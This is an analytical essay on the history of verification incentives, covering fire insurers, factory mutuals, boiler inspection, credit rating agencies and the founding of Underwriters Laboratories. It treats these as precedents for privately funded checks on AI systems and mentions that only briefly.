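# Insurers and testing laboratories as historical precedents for privately funded verification

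## Who pays for a check and who bears its errors

Buyers often cannot tell whether a product is safe or a promise to pay is sound, so they rely on someone else to check. American businesses have paid for such checks in different ways. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, reports that fire insurers backed the company in the 1890s, when it was a small laboratory in Chicago, and had it test arc lamps, sockets, switches and wires. If a bad socket burned down a building they had insured, those insurers had to pay for it. A century later, the sellers of bonds backed by home loans paid credit rating agencies to grade the bonds. Many of the top-graded bonds lost much of their value in 2007 and 2008, and the investors who held them bore the losses.

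Testing a socket and grading a bond are both forms of verification, which means checking a claim about a product, a security or an AI system against evidence that the claimant does not control. They differ in what the checker loses when it makes a mistake. A loss-bearing checker pays out of its own money when something it passed goes wrong, as a fire insurer does when a building burns. A fee-paid checker earns a fee for its assessment and bears no direct loss if the assessment is wrong. It may lose customers or its reputation, and a court may order it to pay damages, but a rating agency owes bondholders nothing merely because a bond defaulted. The Chicago laboratory did not pay claims itself, but the insurers behind it did, which is why they wanted its findings. Insurers have now begun to sell cover on AI systems, and in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of one firm in that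 business asks whether verification there will turn into box-ticking.

### The free-rider problem

Whoever makes a check bears its whole cost, while everyone who relies on the result shares the benefit. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) gives an example of how large this gap can be. A firm raises $1 million from 10,000 lenders with $100 each. Its project will be worth $1.4 million with a probability of 80% and $1 million with a probability of 20%, and only the firm will see which. Because the firm could claim the lower value and keep the difference, the lenders' only protection is to set a fixed debt of about $1.31 million and threaten to shut the project down if the firm doesn't pay it. In Diamond's example, a shutdown leaves nothing for anybody. The firm cannot pay when the project is worth only $1 million, so there is a 20% chance that a shutdown destroys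 $1 million, an expected loss of $200,000.

A lender who knew the project's real value would avoid this waste by accepting $1 million whenever the project was worth only that much. Finding out the value costs $200 and would save $200,000, but no single lender has a reason to pay for it, because each one's share would be $20 even if the lenders kept the entire saving. They can't all check separately either, because that would cost $2 million, twice the loan.

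One party could check on behalf of all, but Diamond points out that the others cannot observe whether it did the work. Delegation is therefore worthwhile only if the cost of the check, plus the cost of keeping the checker honest, is less than both the waste it prevents and the cost of everyone checking separately. Diamond's solution is to make the checker a bank, which borrows from small savers at a fixed rate, lends their money to many firms, and fails if it cannot repay. A bank that skips its checks risks failing, which makes it a loss-bearing checker. Lending to many firms lowers the chance that a bank that did its checks will fail through bad luck alone.

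A checker might instead sell its findings to everyone who wants them, but then it has to stop customers from passing them on. John Moody began selling bond ratings to investors in 1909, and his competitors did the same. In the 1970s the agencies switched to charging bond issuers. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, give the photocopier, which made ratings easier to share, as a prominent explanation. They think it may have mattered as much that small and new firms wanted ratings and found them hard to get without paying. In their model, investors who can free-ride on each other buy too little information. When bond sellers pay and can withhold unwelcome results, they buy too much information, and what they publish gives a skewed picture.

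### Payment, selection and loss

Three things about a checker therefore need asking: who pays it, who selects it, and who loses money when it is wrong.

The party that pays for a check usually also selects the checker, but these can be different parties, and the difference matters. Pagano and Volpin (2010), in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, describe ratings shopping, in which issuers could approach several rating agencies and take only the most favourable rating. One reform they considered would have made issuers pay an upfront fee regardless of the rating and banned open shopping. They expected little from it because an issuer could still study the agencies' models, identify the most generous agency and keep hiring it. They preferred to have investors pay, though they conceded that free-riding could then reduce the agencies' income.

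A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested new rules for selecting and paying auditors. Industrial plants there had to commission pollution audits, and they chose and paid their own auditors. According to the evaluation organisation 3ie, the trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 of which moved to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to those plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent agencies re-measured a random selection of the auditors' results. In the second year auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically above it. Under the new system auditors reported more truthfully,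 far fewer plants passed falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. The trial changed payment, selection and the consequences of error together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. None of these auditors stood to pay for the damage caused by pollution, so fee-paid checkers can evidently do careful work without that liability if somebody funds and carries out checks on them.

Rating agencies arranged to bear very few direct losses from their errors. They call their ratings opinions, and the economist Lawrence J. White thinks they like the word because it makes them sound like speakers protected by the First Amendment. Pagano and Volpin add that the law treated the agencies as financial publishers, which gave them considerable legal privileges.

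Cole and Cooley think that critics have made too much of who pays. In their model, an agency's need to keep its reputation can sustain sound ratings whether issuers or investors pay, and they put more of the blame on regulations that tie what banks and funds may hold to a bond's rating. An investor under such a rule may welcome an inflated rating, because it lets him buy a bond that the rule would otherwise forbid. Cooley formerly sat on the board of managers of the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which is a possible source of bias but doesn't refute their argument. If Cole and Cooley are right, the people who rely on a check may not want it to be strict.

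### Certification, rating, audit and insurance

These four words overlap in ordinary speech, but the work behind them differs.

Certification is a finding that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. The British standards body BSI's *Conformity assessment. Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* classes it as a third-party activity, since the certifier is neither the supplier nor the customer. The applicant normally pays. Underwriters Laboratories also came to charge manufacturers, whether their products passed or failed. According to the international standard for certifiers of management systems (a company's procedures for quality or information security, for instance), a certifier's reliance on fees from its clients is a potential threat to its impartiality. Accredia (2019), the Italian body that accredits certifiers, repeats this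 point in its guidance and gives particular attention to certifiers with only a few clients, or with one client that matters more than the rest.

A bond rating grades how likely the borrower is to honour the terms of the debt. Errors in a rating are much harder to prove than errors in a certificate. A socket that overheats in testing has failed, but a single default does not prove a rating wrong, because the grade allowed for some defaults. Only the record of many bonds over several years can show that an agency's ratings were too generous, and by then the agency has long since collected its fees.

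An audit examines what an organisation has done or recorded, such as its accounts or emissions, and reports whether the organisation's own statements about it are accurate. The audited organisation commonly hires the auditor. Pagano and Volpin see the same conflict of interest in auditing as in ratings, and observe that regulators had been much more lenient with rating agencies than with auditing firms.

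An insurer takes on part of a possible loss in exchange for a premium, and it checks the risk to set the premium or reduce the loss. It need not publish what it finds. Outsiders may take some reassurance from an insurer's willingness to sell a policy, but the insurer generally keeps the evidence behind that decision private.

### The parts of an insurance policy

The customer, or policyholder, pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay for a specified kind of loss up to a limit. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to accept the risk, on what terms and at what price. Most policies have a deductible, which is the first part of any loss and is paid by the policyholder. With a deductible of $50,000, a fire that does $300,000 of damage costs the insurer $250,000.

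Underwriting is difficult because customers differ in risk and change their behaviour. Those who know they are bad risks are the most eager to buy insurance at an average price, a problem economists call adverse selection. According to the Cato Institute's *Repairing Insurance Markets*, a company that predicts claims less well than its rivals ends up with too many customers at rates too low to cover them, and must then correct its prices or go out of business.

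Insurance also creates moral hazard, which means that customers have less incentive to take care because someone else will pay for the loss. The owner of a fully insured factory, for example, has less reason to replace old wiring. A deductible restores some of that incentive. Insurers can also charge careless customers more, monitor them, or refuse to cover them (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Liability insurers pay for harm that their customers do to others. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, count seven kinds of activity by which these insurers deal with adverse selection and moral hazard, ranging from pricing and contract wording to research and dealings with public regulators. Scholars dispute whether such measures only limit the carelessness that insurance creates or make the world safer than it would be without insurance. Trout,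 who works for an AI insurance start-up, argues that insurance can make the world safer under the right conditions, but also collects many cases where it did not.

The company named on a policy may keep only part of the risk. A reinsurer insures insurers, taking a share of the premiums and paying a share of the claims. A managing general agent designs, sells and underwrites policies for insurers who supply the capital. It usually earns commission, so it may lose little when a customer it examined has a fire.

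### When an insurer inspects

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors, explain in an article for the Cato Institute why a company that sells protection against losses should want fewer of them. Once the policyholder has paid the premium, any covered loss falls on the insurer, and so any loss that somebody prevents is money the insurer keeps. Whether prevention is worth its cost depends on how much of the loss the insurer would have paid. In its simplest form, an insurer inspects when

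c < s × (p0 − p1) × L

where c is the cost of the inspection, s is the insurer's share of the loss, p0 and p1 are the probabilities of a loss without and with the inspection, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a fire would do $1 million of damage, and a $4,000 inspection would lower its probability over the year from 2% to 1%. The inspection prevents an expected loss of $10,000, so an insurer that carries the whole risk would pay for it. An insurer that has passed nine-tenths of the risk to reinsurers would not, because it would save only $1,000. An insurer breaks even on the inspection if it keeps 40% of the risk. Below that share it loses money by inspecting, even though the inspection still saves all the parties together more than it costs.

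If ten insurers each carry a tenth of the risk, they are in the same position as Diamond's lenders. None of them will inspect alone, but each would gain by paying $400 towards a joint inspection. Insurers do share costs this way. Ben-Shahar and Logue mention industry-owned rating bureaus, which pool information about risks and are most useful to small insurers with little data of their own. Testing a lamp socket offers a further saving, because one test can inform the underwriting of every building that uses the same model.

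If a checker is paid only in fees, s is zero and no inspection with a positive cost passes the test. The checker may still be thorough, but only because of its fees, its reputation, its professional standards or the threat of a lawsuit.

An insurer could skip the inspection and charge for the higher risk. In the example, it would expect to pay $20,000 a year in claims. A rival that inspected would expect to pay $14,000, with $10,000 going to claims and $4,000 to the inspector, so it could offer a lower premium. These figures leave out whatever the owner spends on repairs. Ben-Shahar and Logue base much of their case for insurers as safety regulators on this kind of competition.

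Competition can also discourage insurers from inspecting. Suppose an inspection of a building insured for $1 million costs $15,000 and halves the risk for five years, saving $10,000 a year. The insurer can count on only the first year's saving, because the owner may then take the safer building to a competitor who charges less, having never paid for an inspector. Trout reports that empirical studies fit this reasoning, with monopoly insurers investing more in preventing losses. Insurers also have less reason to inspect when policies are small. A hundred policies of $10,000 add up to the same $1 million, but an inspection that lowers the risk on one of them by one percentage point saves only $100, so no insurer will send an engineer. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention.

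The hardest quantities to estimate are p0 and p1. Fire insurers can estimate them from long records of claims, but an insurer covering a new technology has few past losses to work from. According to Trout, insurers entering a new market prefer to sell small or limited policies, spend little on studying the risk beforehand and learn from the claims that come in. They cannot safely learn this way about losses large enough to ruin them, and they typically leave the market when a new risk of that size appears.

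## Insurers that inspected what they insured

In the 1830s Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, installed fire-protection equipment in his mill and asked his insurer for a lower premium. According to Wikiwand's *Zachariah Allen*, the company refused, saying it knew nothing about his mill or his equipment. The local history site Small State Big History explains that insurers at the time used premiums from low-risk customers to subsidise high-risk ones, and ignored a customer's record of losses when setting rates. In 1835 Allen and several other owners set up their own insurer, the Providence Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company.

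A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders. *Our history*, published by FM, the modern successor of these companies, reports that they would insure only factories that were good risks, and would return whatever premiums remained at the end of a policy term. Members also agreed to pay more if losses ran high. As late as 1878, members of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, which opened in 1850, signed notes promising five times their cash premium in an emergency. Neither that company nor any of the associated factory mutuals called for extra money between 1850 and 1900.

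### What the mill inspectors required

The members owned the insurer, but inspections were not thorough at first. Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, describes them as desultory. The president or secretary of a company visited each mill about once a year, usually a few weeks before the policy expired. The companies kept no tables of losses by type of mill and relied on the memories of two men.

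Edward Atkinson became president of the Boston company in 1878, when mills were growing larger and taller and their machines faster. He cancelled insurance for mills that fell short of his standard and arranged quarterly inspections, with the mutuals sharing the cost. He also had past losses sorted into ten classes of property. Claims had used up more than 60% of the premiums in one class but only 10% in another. The company raised its rates for the worst classes and required better protection.

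The mutuals came to require pumps, pipes and hydrants, which cost up to about five cents per square foot of floor, and automatic sprinklers, which cost about three cents. According to FM's history, the mutuals championed the sprinkler after its introduction in 1874, but Atkinson remembered more resistance. A few manufacturers had installed sprinklers voluntarily, while some of his fellow insurers were sceptical and two were firmly opposed. In 1880 he told them that sprinklers must become a condition of insurance, whatever they cost. Installation was more than half done after ten years and complete after twenty.

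The inspectors also objected to how mills were built. Many mills had pitched roofs with boxed-in eaves, where rats made nests of oily waste that caught fire by itself. The mutuals had the boxing removed and later stopped accepting such roofs. They replaced iron fire doors, which warped in the heat, with wooden doors clad in tin.

Much of the remaining work was housekeeping. Old fire records showed that broken lanterns had caused many losses, and Atkinson's staff found no safe lanterns in use in the mills. They needed five years to develop a cheap one with a manufacturer. After a hot bearing started a fire, they tested the lubricating oil and found that it lost 24% of its weight or volume in ten hours at 140 degrees. Only one safe mineral oil was on sale. Atkinson told the other makers that he would warn every member against their products, and they threatened to sue him. A year later he wanted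 some of the volatile oil for an experiment and could not find any for sale. Several members told him they had saved more on lubricants over two years than they had paid for insurance.

The mutuals did this research in a shared laboratory. *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, a historical note on the founder, dates the laboratory to 1886. Atkinson stressed that its experts had no outside interests in the pumps, valves, sprinklers and oils they tested. The companies gave members free lists of acceptable equipment and makers.

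### Losses, premiums and the members' gains

Over its first fifty years the Boston company paid about $4 million for 1,927 fires, an average of 16.5 cents for every $100 insured. Its premiums in 1850 and 1851 were about $1 per $100, based on rates that Atkinson understood to be three-quarters of what ordinary insurers charged. In 1878 they were about 85 cents. Members' net cost was lower because they received dividends, which grew as losses fell, but Atkinson does not give the net cost for each year.

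Inspection does not fully explain the mutuals' record, because they also turned away bad mills, and Atkinson thought the quality of a mill's managers mattered as much as the building. He reviewed the large fires of the previous twenty years and judged that full sprinkler protection would have saved at least 4 of the 16.5 cents. This was an expert's estimate, but he had a stake in the answer and no matched group of uninspected mills for comparison.

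The paper mills are somewhat better evidence. The mutuals kept insuring them despite losses far above average, but raised their rates and persuaded the owners to change the mills' layout and construction. In the ten years before 1900, the Boston company had no loss above $5,000 on any paper mill. Because the mutuals kept these customers, selection probably explains less of the improvement, though sprinklers, which were spreading through the mills in the same years, may explain some of it.

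Suppose 100 equal mills form a mutual, and each can spend $500 a year on precautions that reduce its expected fire losses by $2,000. An owner who skips them saves $500. This adds $2,000 to the group's expected claims, but his share is only $20, so he comes out $480 ahead. If every owner does this, each loses $2,000 to save $500. An inspector who makes them all take the precautions leaves each one $1,500 better off, minus his share of the inspector's cost. Every member therefore has a reason to want the others inspected and to accept inspection himself.

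Mutual ownership also eased the problem of an insurer paying to improve a building and then losing the customer to a cheaper rival. The savings went back to the policyholders, who owned the insurer and so had less reason to leave. They also avoided losses that never appeared in the claims. Atkinson thought that interrupting a profitable business often hurt its owner more than the property damage did.

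### Boiler insurance

Steam boilers were inspected before they were insured. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, traces boiler insurance to a disastrous explosion in England in 1854. A public meeting followed, and in 1855 steam users formed an association in Manchester to prevent explosions, but it did not pay for losses. In 1859 the company now called Vulcan became the first to add an insurance policy to the inspection service.

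The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination of inspection and insurance to the United States in 1866. Its founders had debated the idea in a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club. According to Munich Re, they reasoned that insurance would be both an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection was good.

Fitch, writing for the company's fiftieth anniversary, put inspection expenses at about half of premium income. Most of the money went on wages and travel for the skilled mechanics who had to visit each boiler. An early monthly report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* lists 180 visits to examine 332 boilers. Inspections cost the most per boiler at small plants in thinly settled districts.

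According to Fitch's figures, the mechanics found 178,992 defects in 1915, 22,077 of them dangerous. The figures include 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

The insurers could not rely on premiums alone because they did not know how much to charge. Explosions were rare, and the harm they did depended on chance, such as who was standing in the boiler's path. One in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 killed 58 people, injured 117 others, and caused about $250,000 in property damage. Fitch thought this hazard was no easier to calculate than the timing of earthquakes, and that the wisest protection was the best possible inspection.

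Inspection could also pay for itself with only a small reduction in risk. In the Hartford company's early days, a plant with two boilers might buy $4,000 of cover for $40 a year. If the insurer spent half the premium on inspection, it would recover that $20 by lowering the yearly chance of a total loss by half a percentage point. The owner gained more than the insurer, since a large explosion could easily cost him more than $4,000.

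Fitch gives no explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers, so it is harder to establish whether the insured ones exploded less often. He does report that inspection produced a declining loss ratio, by which he means the financial losses from explosions, not their number. A loss ratio can fall because boilers become safer, but also because an insurer refuses the worst ones or raises its prices.

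The closest Fitch comes to comparing insured and uninsured boilers is his discussion of railway locomotives, whose boilers were mostly uninsured and had an exceptionally bad record. But locomotive boilers work under different conditions from factory boilers, and Fitch doesn't account for the possibility that safer owners were more likely to buy insurance. Owners who were worried about their boilers also had a reason to buy it, so the bias could run in either direction. Locomotive explosions became noticeably rarer after a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, took control of the boilers' design and inspection. If the new rules caused the decline, inspection may have worked without an insurer's involvement.

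Trout distinguishes between reducing harm despite moral hazard and selling a useful service. A company may buy insurance because the insurer's engineers prevent losses better than its own staff, a gain from the division of labour that he calls a specialisation effect. Boiler insurance fits this description well, because when half the premium goes to inspection, customers are buying expert maintenance as well as a promise to pay if the boiler fails.

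### Why ordinary fire insurers inspected less

Stock companies, which belong to shareholders, sold most American fire insurance. Atkinson estimated that the factory mutuals covered only about 4% of the country's insured fire risks. He accused the stock insurers of "betting that bad risks will not burn", though he also praised their efforts over the previous decade, especially in Boston.

The difference came partly from how the companies found customers. The mutuals worked from their own offices, employed no agents or brokers and paid no commissions. Stock insurers commonly sold through agents, who earned a percentage of the premium but did not pay for fire losses. If sprinklers cut a warehouse's annual premium from $1,000 to $500, an agent on a 15% commission would lose $75 a year. If the insurer refused to cover the warehouse, he would lose the whole $150.

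Selling was also expensive. Atkinson estimated that Americans paid more than $90 million in premiums in 1882, that 60% of this went to losses, and that the rest did not quite cover the companies' expenses. That left little money for engineers. Boiler insurers also paid commissions, but they still spent about half their premiums on inspection.

Large buildings brought back the free-rider problem, because several stock companies would each take a small part of the risk. The factory mutuals also divided large mills among themselves, with the Boston company usually taking two parts and each of the other senior companies one. They avoided the problem by paying for a joint inspection service.

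Stock insurers also covered crowded city districts, where inspecting one building did little to reduce the danger from the one next door. For this reason, Atkinson would not extend the mutual system to such districts. He recalled asking the president of a prosperous Boston insurer, around 1850, to cover a cotton mill, and the president joked that he would not insure cotton mills against fire at any rate. The great Boston fire of 1872 ruined the president's company.

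Insurers had to act together against danger on this scale. Crawford and Goh (2025) calculate in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* that American fire insurers made a net underwriting loss of nearly $80 million between 1860 and 1907. The insurers' trade association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, spent $183,635 on a study of fire defences in 55 large cities, which it published in 1906. Within eighteen months of the first report, 43 of the cities had spent $5 million on improvements.

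Atkinson did not think having shareholders was the obstacle. In 1883 he proposed a stock company for Boston that would spend $300,000 of its $1 million capital on pumps, pipes and hydrants, employ its own inspectors, and charge 20% less than its rivals for insurance. He was still recommending the idea in 1900.

### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of the work of safety regulators, sometimes better. Insurers and regulators both have to find out how people behave, decide which precautions are worthwhile, and attach consequences to ignoring them. Government inspectors earn nothing extra for preventing accidents and often see only a small sample of what they regulate. Courts learn only what the parties to a case choose to present. An insurer has records of many losses, pays for its mistakes and has to compete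 for customers.

Pricing is the most basic of the tools they list, which also include deductibles. In their condensed version for the Cato Institute, they compare a premium that varies with risk to a tax on dangerous behaviour. If sprinklers earn a discount of $300 a year, an owner who can have them for $200 will install them, and one who would have to pay $500 will not. A regulator who made sprinklers compulsory would make both owners pay for them.

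Premiums are a poor guide to risk when losses are few and large. Only three of Atkinson's ten classes contained enough properties to support a reliable rate, because a single big fire in a smaller class could distort its average for years. Insurers can instead make a precaution a condition of cover, as the mutuals did with sprinklers. They can also refuse a customer or exclude a particular danger. Atkinson refused to insure mills lit by gasoline vapour, and his company covered a mill's buildings, but not its soft coal, against fires that started when the coal ignited by itself.

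Insurers that monitor their customers often advise them too. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that a customer knows which precautions he has taken, but the insurer may know better how much those precautions reduce the risk. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to examine how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste.

Research suits insurers because it benefits more people than the one who pays for it. Ben-Shahar and Logue make the same point about Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each device also protects other owners. Insurers have often given a 20% discount for fitting it. Insurers also lobby governments to make safety measures compulsory.

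Insurers can use these tools only on losses they cover and behaviour they can see. Health insurers pay for injuries from dangerous products, but they do not track which products their customers buy, so Ben-Shahar and Logue expect the manufacturers' liability insurers to do better. The Boston mutual's fire policies covered buildings, machinery and stock, so a worker's death added nothing to a claim. Early boiler policies were similar, although by Fitch's time they also covered the owner's liability for deaths and injuries.

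Neither Atkinson nor Fitch measured whether insured customers took better care than they would have without insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence from workers' compensation, where tying an employer's premium to its past claims appears to have improved safety, especially at larger firms. Critics doubt that such results are common. Trout would like AI developers to have a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, but expects one to form only if governments intervene.

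Insurers use the last group of tools after a loss. Claims adjusters turn vague legal standards into simple rules about fault and payment. An insurer can also accept applications largely on trust, check closely only those of customers who later make a claim, and refuse to pay anyone who lied about something important. This costs much less than investigating every applicant, and it gives all of them a reason to tell the truth.

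It also gives the insurer a way to save money without preventing any fires. Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge that an insurer might write vague questions so that it can later accuse a customer of misleading it, and they look to the courts to punish this. After the Boston fire, Atkinson helped settle claims on the failed stock companies and found exceptions in very small type, some of which left little more than the skeleton of a building insured. His own company had one lawsuit with a member in fifty years, over a mill that had collapsed before it burned, and settled it.

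## How fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories

In the early 1890s the stock insurers began to lose money on the buildings they had considered safest. One insurer blamed electricity, telling his colleagues that the most reputable merchants could not all have turned criminal at once. According to Brearley's *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (1916), insurers had expected electric light to cause fewer fires than oil and gas. On 17 August 1892 their electrical inspectors held an emergency meeting at the offices of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, which led to a national code for electrical installations. Electricians could follow the code when fitting a switch, but someone still had to find out whether the switch itself was safe.

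William Merrill, who had trained as an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked as an inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, a local association of insurers. He urged the Board to have electrical equipment tested before manufacturers released it to the public, but the Board turned him down. The only reason Brearley (1923) gives in *A Symbol of Safety* is that the Board did not feel warranted in authorising a laboratory.

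### The Chicago fair and the first laboratory

In 1892 the companies engaged to insure the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago considered refusing, because the 1893 fair would run miles of electric wiring through buildings faced with jute and plaster. Daniel Burnham, the fair's director, responded with a stronger fire brigade, a better water supply and stricter inspections. Two local insurers' organisations also asked their colleagues in Boston for an expert, and Merrill came to Chicago. According to the Underwriters Laboratories history, his inspections were at least part of the reason the companies insured the fair. Brearley describes a more ordinary job, in which Merrill came as an electrician for the Chicago Underwriters' Association, which also wanted him to solve some problems with the city's automatic fire alarms.

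Merrill then set up a testing room on the third floor of a fire patrol station on Monroe Street. He had a bench, a table, some measuring instruments and a few chairs, worth about $350 in total, and a staff of two, a helper and a clerk. Crawford and Goh say the first funds came from two insurers' associations. According to the company's history, some electrical manufacturers also backed the bureau, so the firms whose goods it tested may have had a stake in it from the beginning.

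Merrill signed the first report, on an asbestos paper, on 24 March 1894. The paper's maker claimed that it was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof but found that it absorbed moisture and could not serve as an insulator. The laboratory and other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and it turned out to be deadly to people who inhaled it. Fire insurers did not pay for lung disease, so they had no financial reason to test whether asbestos caused it.

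Most of this story comes from people with a stake in it. The laboratory owned the copyright to Brearley's 1923 book, National Board officials helped him with his 1916 book, and the 2016 history is the company's own. The historian Scott Gabriel Knowles wrote an independent account in *The Disaster Experts* (2011), and the company reprinted parts of it. Crawford and Goh, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, agree with the company about the main events. They add that the public was complaining about high premiums and that research into fire risks helped insurers justify them.

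### From a local bureau to a national laboratory

In 1895 Merrill's team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. Its reports on electrical fires impressed the National Board, which gave the team a small allowance. The team became the Board's Electrical Bureau.

Acetylene gave the insurers another reason to put their testing in one place. Manufacturers had begun to sell crude acetylene generators for lighting, and some exploded. Insurers' engineers in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta studied the generators separately and published conflicting reports. The National Board formed a committee of engineers and concentrated the tests in Chicago, where William Robinson, a former sprinkler inspector, was already working on them.

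In November 1901 the organisation became a company, Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. Its Illinois charter allowed it to run laboratories and to make contracts with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers. So the laboratory's clients were manufacturers, but insurers would act on its opinion.

In 1903 the National Board set aside money for a fireproof building on East Ohio Street. That year the laboratory also wrote its first standard, which covered tin-clad fire doors and shutters, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. In a 1912 speech reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011), the Board's president, George Babb, said that the Board had paid for the buildings and equipment and took no rent or dividends, while manufacturers paid for the work on their own products.

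### Why insurers paid together

The National Board had a poor record of getting insurers to cooperate. Seventy-five companies founded it in 1866, mainly to agree on premiums and agents' commissions. By 1875 its members collected over 90% of the country's premiums, but any member could win customers by charging a little less than it had promised, and the agreements collapsed. By the spring of 1888 the Board had 25 members, and eight people came to its annual meeting. It recovered after it gave up controlling rates and commissions and took up fire prevention, and by 1896 it had 104 members.

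An agreement to share the cost of testing is easier to keep than an agreement on prices. An insurer that held to agreed prices kept losing customers to cheaper rivals, while one that helped pay for a test lost only the money it contributed.

The 1895 budget works out at $40 a test. Suppose one test keeps a dangerous switch out of insured buildings and prevents $4,000 of expected losses, spread over all insurers in proportion to their size. An insurer with 0.5% of the market would save $20, so it would not pay for the test on its own. Insurers with 90% of the market would together save $3,600. If they split the $40 by size, the small insurer would pay about 22 cents to save $20.

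An insurer outside the association would still save its $20 without paying anything, so the Board did not eliminate free-riding. Wilbur Mallalieu, the Board's general manager, acknowledged in his introduction to Brearley's 1916 book that its members were also helping their competitors. Together, the members covered enough of the market to profit from the tests anyway, but any one of them could have left and kept most of the benefit. The contributions were probably too small to make leaving worth the trouble, and members were already paying for the Board's other work, such as campaigning against laws that made insurers pay the full face value of a policy after a total loss, even if the building had been worth less.

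Even the National Board did not want to pay for the biggest tests alone. Nobody knew how well different steel columns would hold up a burning office building, and the furnace and hydraulic press needed to find out cost about $30,000. The Board shared the expense with the federal government and the factory mutuals, which competed with its members for customers.

Brearley wrote in 1923 that insurers had founded the laboratory out of "pure self-interest". They wanted fewer fires and needed its findings to set premiums.

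### How the results reached buildings

The laboratory sent favourable reports to insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. Insurers could then take a device into account when they priced a building's insurance. They used schedules that started from a base rate for each type of building, with charges for hazards and credits for protection. Of the two best-known schedules, F. C. Moore's added or subtracted fixed amounts, while A. F. Dean's used percentages. If a fault carried a charge of 10 cents in Moore's schedule and 10% in Dean's, either would add 10 cents to a base rate of $1 per $100 of insurance. On a more dangerous building with a base rate of $3, Moore's would still add 10 cents, but Dean's would add 30.

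Insurers could also refuse to cover a building, as they had threatened to do at the fair. This was a stronger threat than a higher premium, because businesses often needed insurance to get credit.

Codes extended the insurers' influence to people who had never dealt with the laboratory. The National Board published an electrical code in 1897 and a model building code in 1905. Many municipalities adopted the building code, sometimes with changes. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurance engineers had founded in 1896, used the laboratory's findings in its own standards. The Board printed these standards and gave away as many as 400,000 copies in some years. In 1914 the three organisations agreed that the laboratory alone would judge whether a device was suitable.

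Buyers began to ask for approved goods as well. Brearley describes a 1922 auction in Brooklyn where dealers bid $10 a hundred for electrical receptacles after the auctioneer assured them that the laboratory had approved the goods. When the buyer found out that it had not, the auctioneer had to sell them again, and the best offer was $4. One auction doesn't show what approval was worth in general, but even these dealers, whom a witness called the cheapest kind, offered much less for goods without it.

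### From sample to label

A manufacturer applied to the laboratory with a description of his product, and the laboratory told him how many samples to send and in what sizes. For very large machines, such as industrial boilers, the engineers travelled to the manufacturer at his expense.

The engineers then tried to make the samples fail. One of them summed up the method as "We give it hell." They operated a batch of switches 6,000 times. They heated fire doors in a furnace for an hour, up to 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and turned a fire hose on them while they were still glowing. They drove flames against roofing with a 45-mile-an-hour wind. They pumped water into fire hose until it burst. They also stretched strips of its rubber until they snapped, measured the sulphur, and burned samples to examine the ash. The chemical tests were meant to show how long the rubber would last, which a buyer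 could not judge because fabric covered it.

In 1916 an investigation took a month on average, though some took ten days and others six months. About half the products passed. A pass meant that the product met a definite standard, which manufacturers were free to exceed.

The laboratory's own histories disagree about how much the engineers helped manufacturers. According to the 2016 history, the engineers took pride in not acting as consultants for products that failed. But Brearley wrote in 1923 that hundreds of successful products owed much to the engineers' early criticism. His earlier book describes an inventor who improved a stovepipe fitting over repeated tests, with free advice from the inspectors. Such advice can make products safer, but an engineer who suggested a change may find it harder to admit that it didn't work.

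The engineers' findings next went to a council of outside experts, and the laboratory issued no report without the council's approval. In 1914 the council had 22 members from the United States and Canada, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards. By 1923 there were five councils, ranging from eight members for burglary protection to 48 for electricity. Knowles considers the councils significant in the history of American risk prevention. According to the company's history, the members had no personal or business conflicts of interest, but many were prominent insurance underwriters, who were independent of the manufacturers but represented the companies that would pay for fires.

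After the council approved a product, an engineer visited the factory to check that it could make the product in commercial quantities. The laboratory wrote a handbook of examinations and tests for its local inspector and gave the manufacturer a copy, so both knew what the inspector could demand. The laboratory handed over the labels only after the inspector had checked the first lot against the handbook. The label was a certification mark, which a testing body allows on products it has found to meet a published standard.

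Inspectors kept coming back, usually when a lot was ready to ship but sometimes without warning. The manufacturer could not change the design, even to improve it, or move production to another factory without consulting the laboratory. The laboratory inspected products that were impractical to label, such as sprinklers, in much the same way. It repeated its tests of other products, such as fire pumps and acetylene generators, at least once a year.

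### Merrill's case against testing only a sample

In a May 1914 speech to the National Fire Protection Association, reproduced in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), Merrill said that his inspectors visited about 1,000 factories in about 100 industries, daily or as often as necessary. Manufacturers had used about 40 million labels in the previous year, compared with 30 million the year before and a few thousand when the service began nine years earlier. Sixty per cent of the laboratory's work by then took place outside its buildings.

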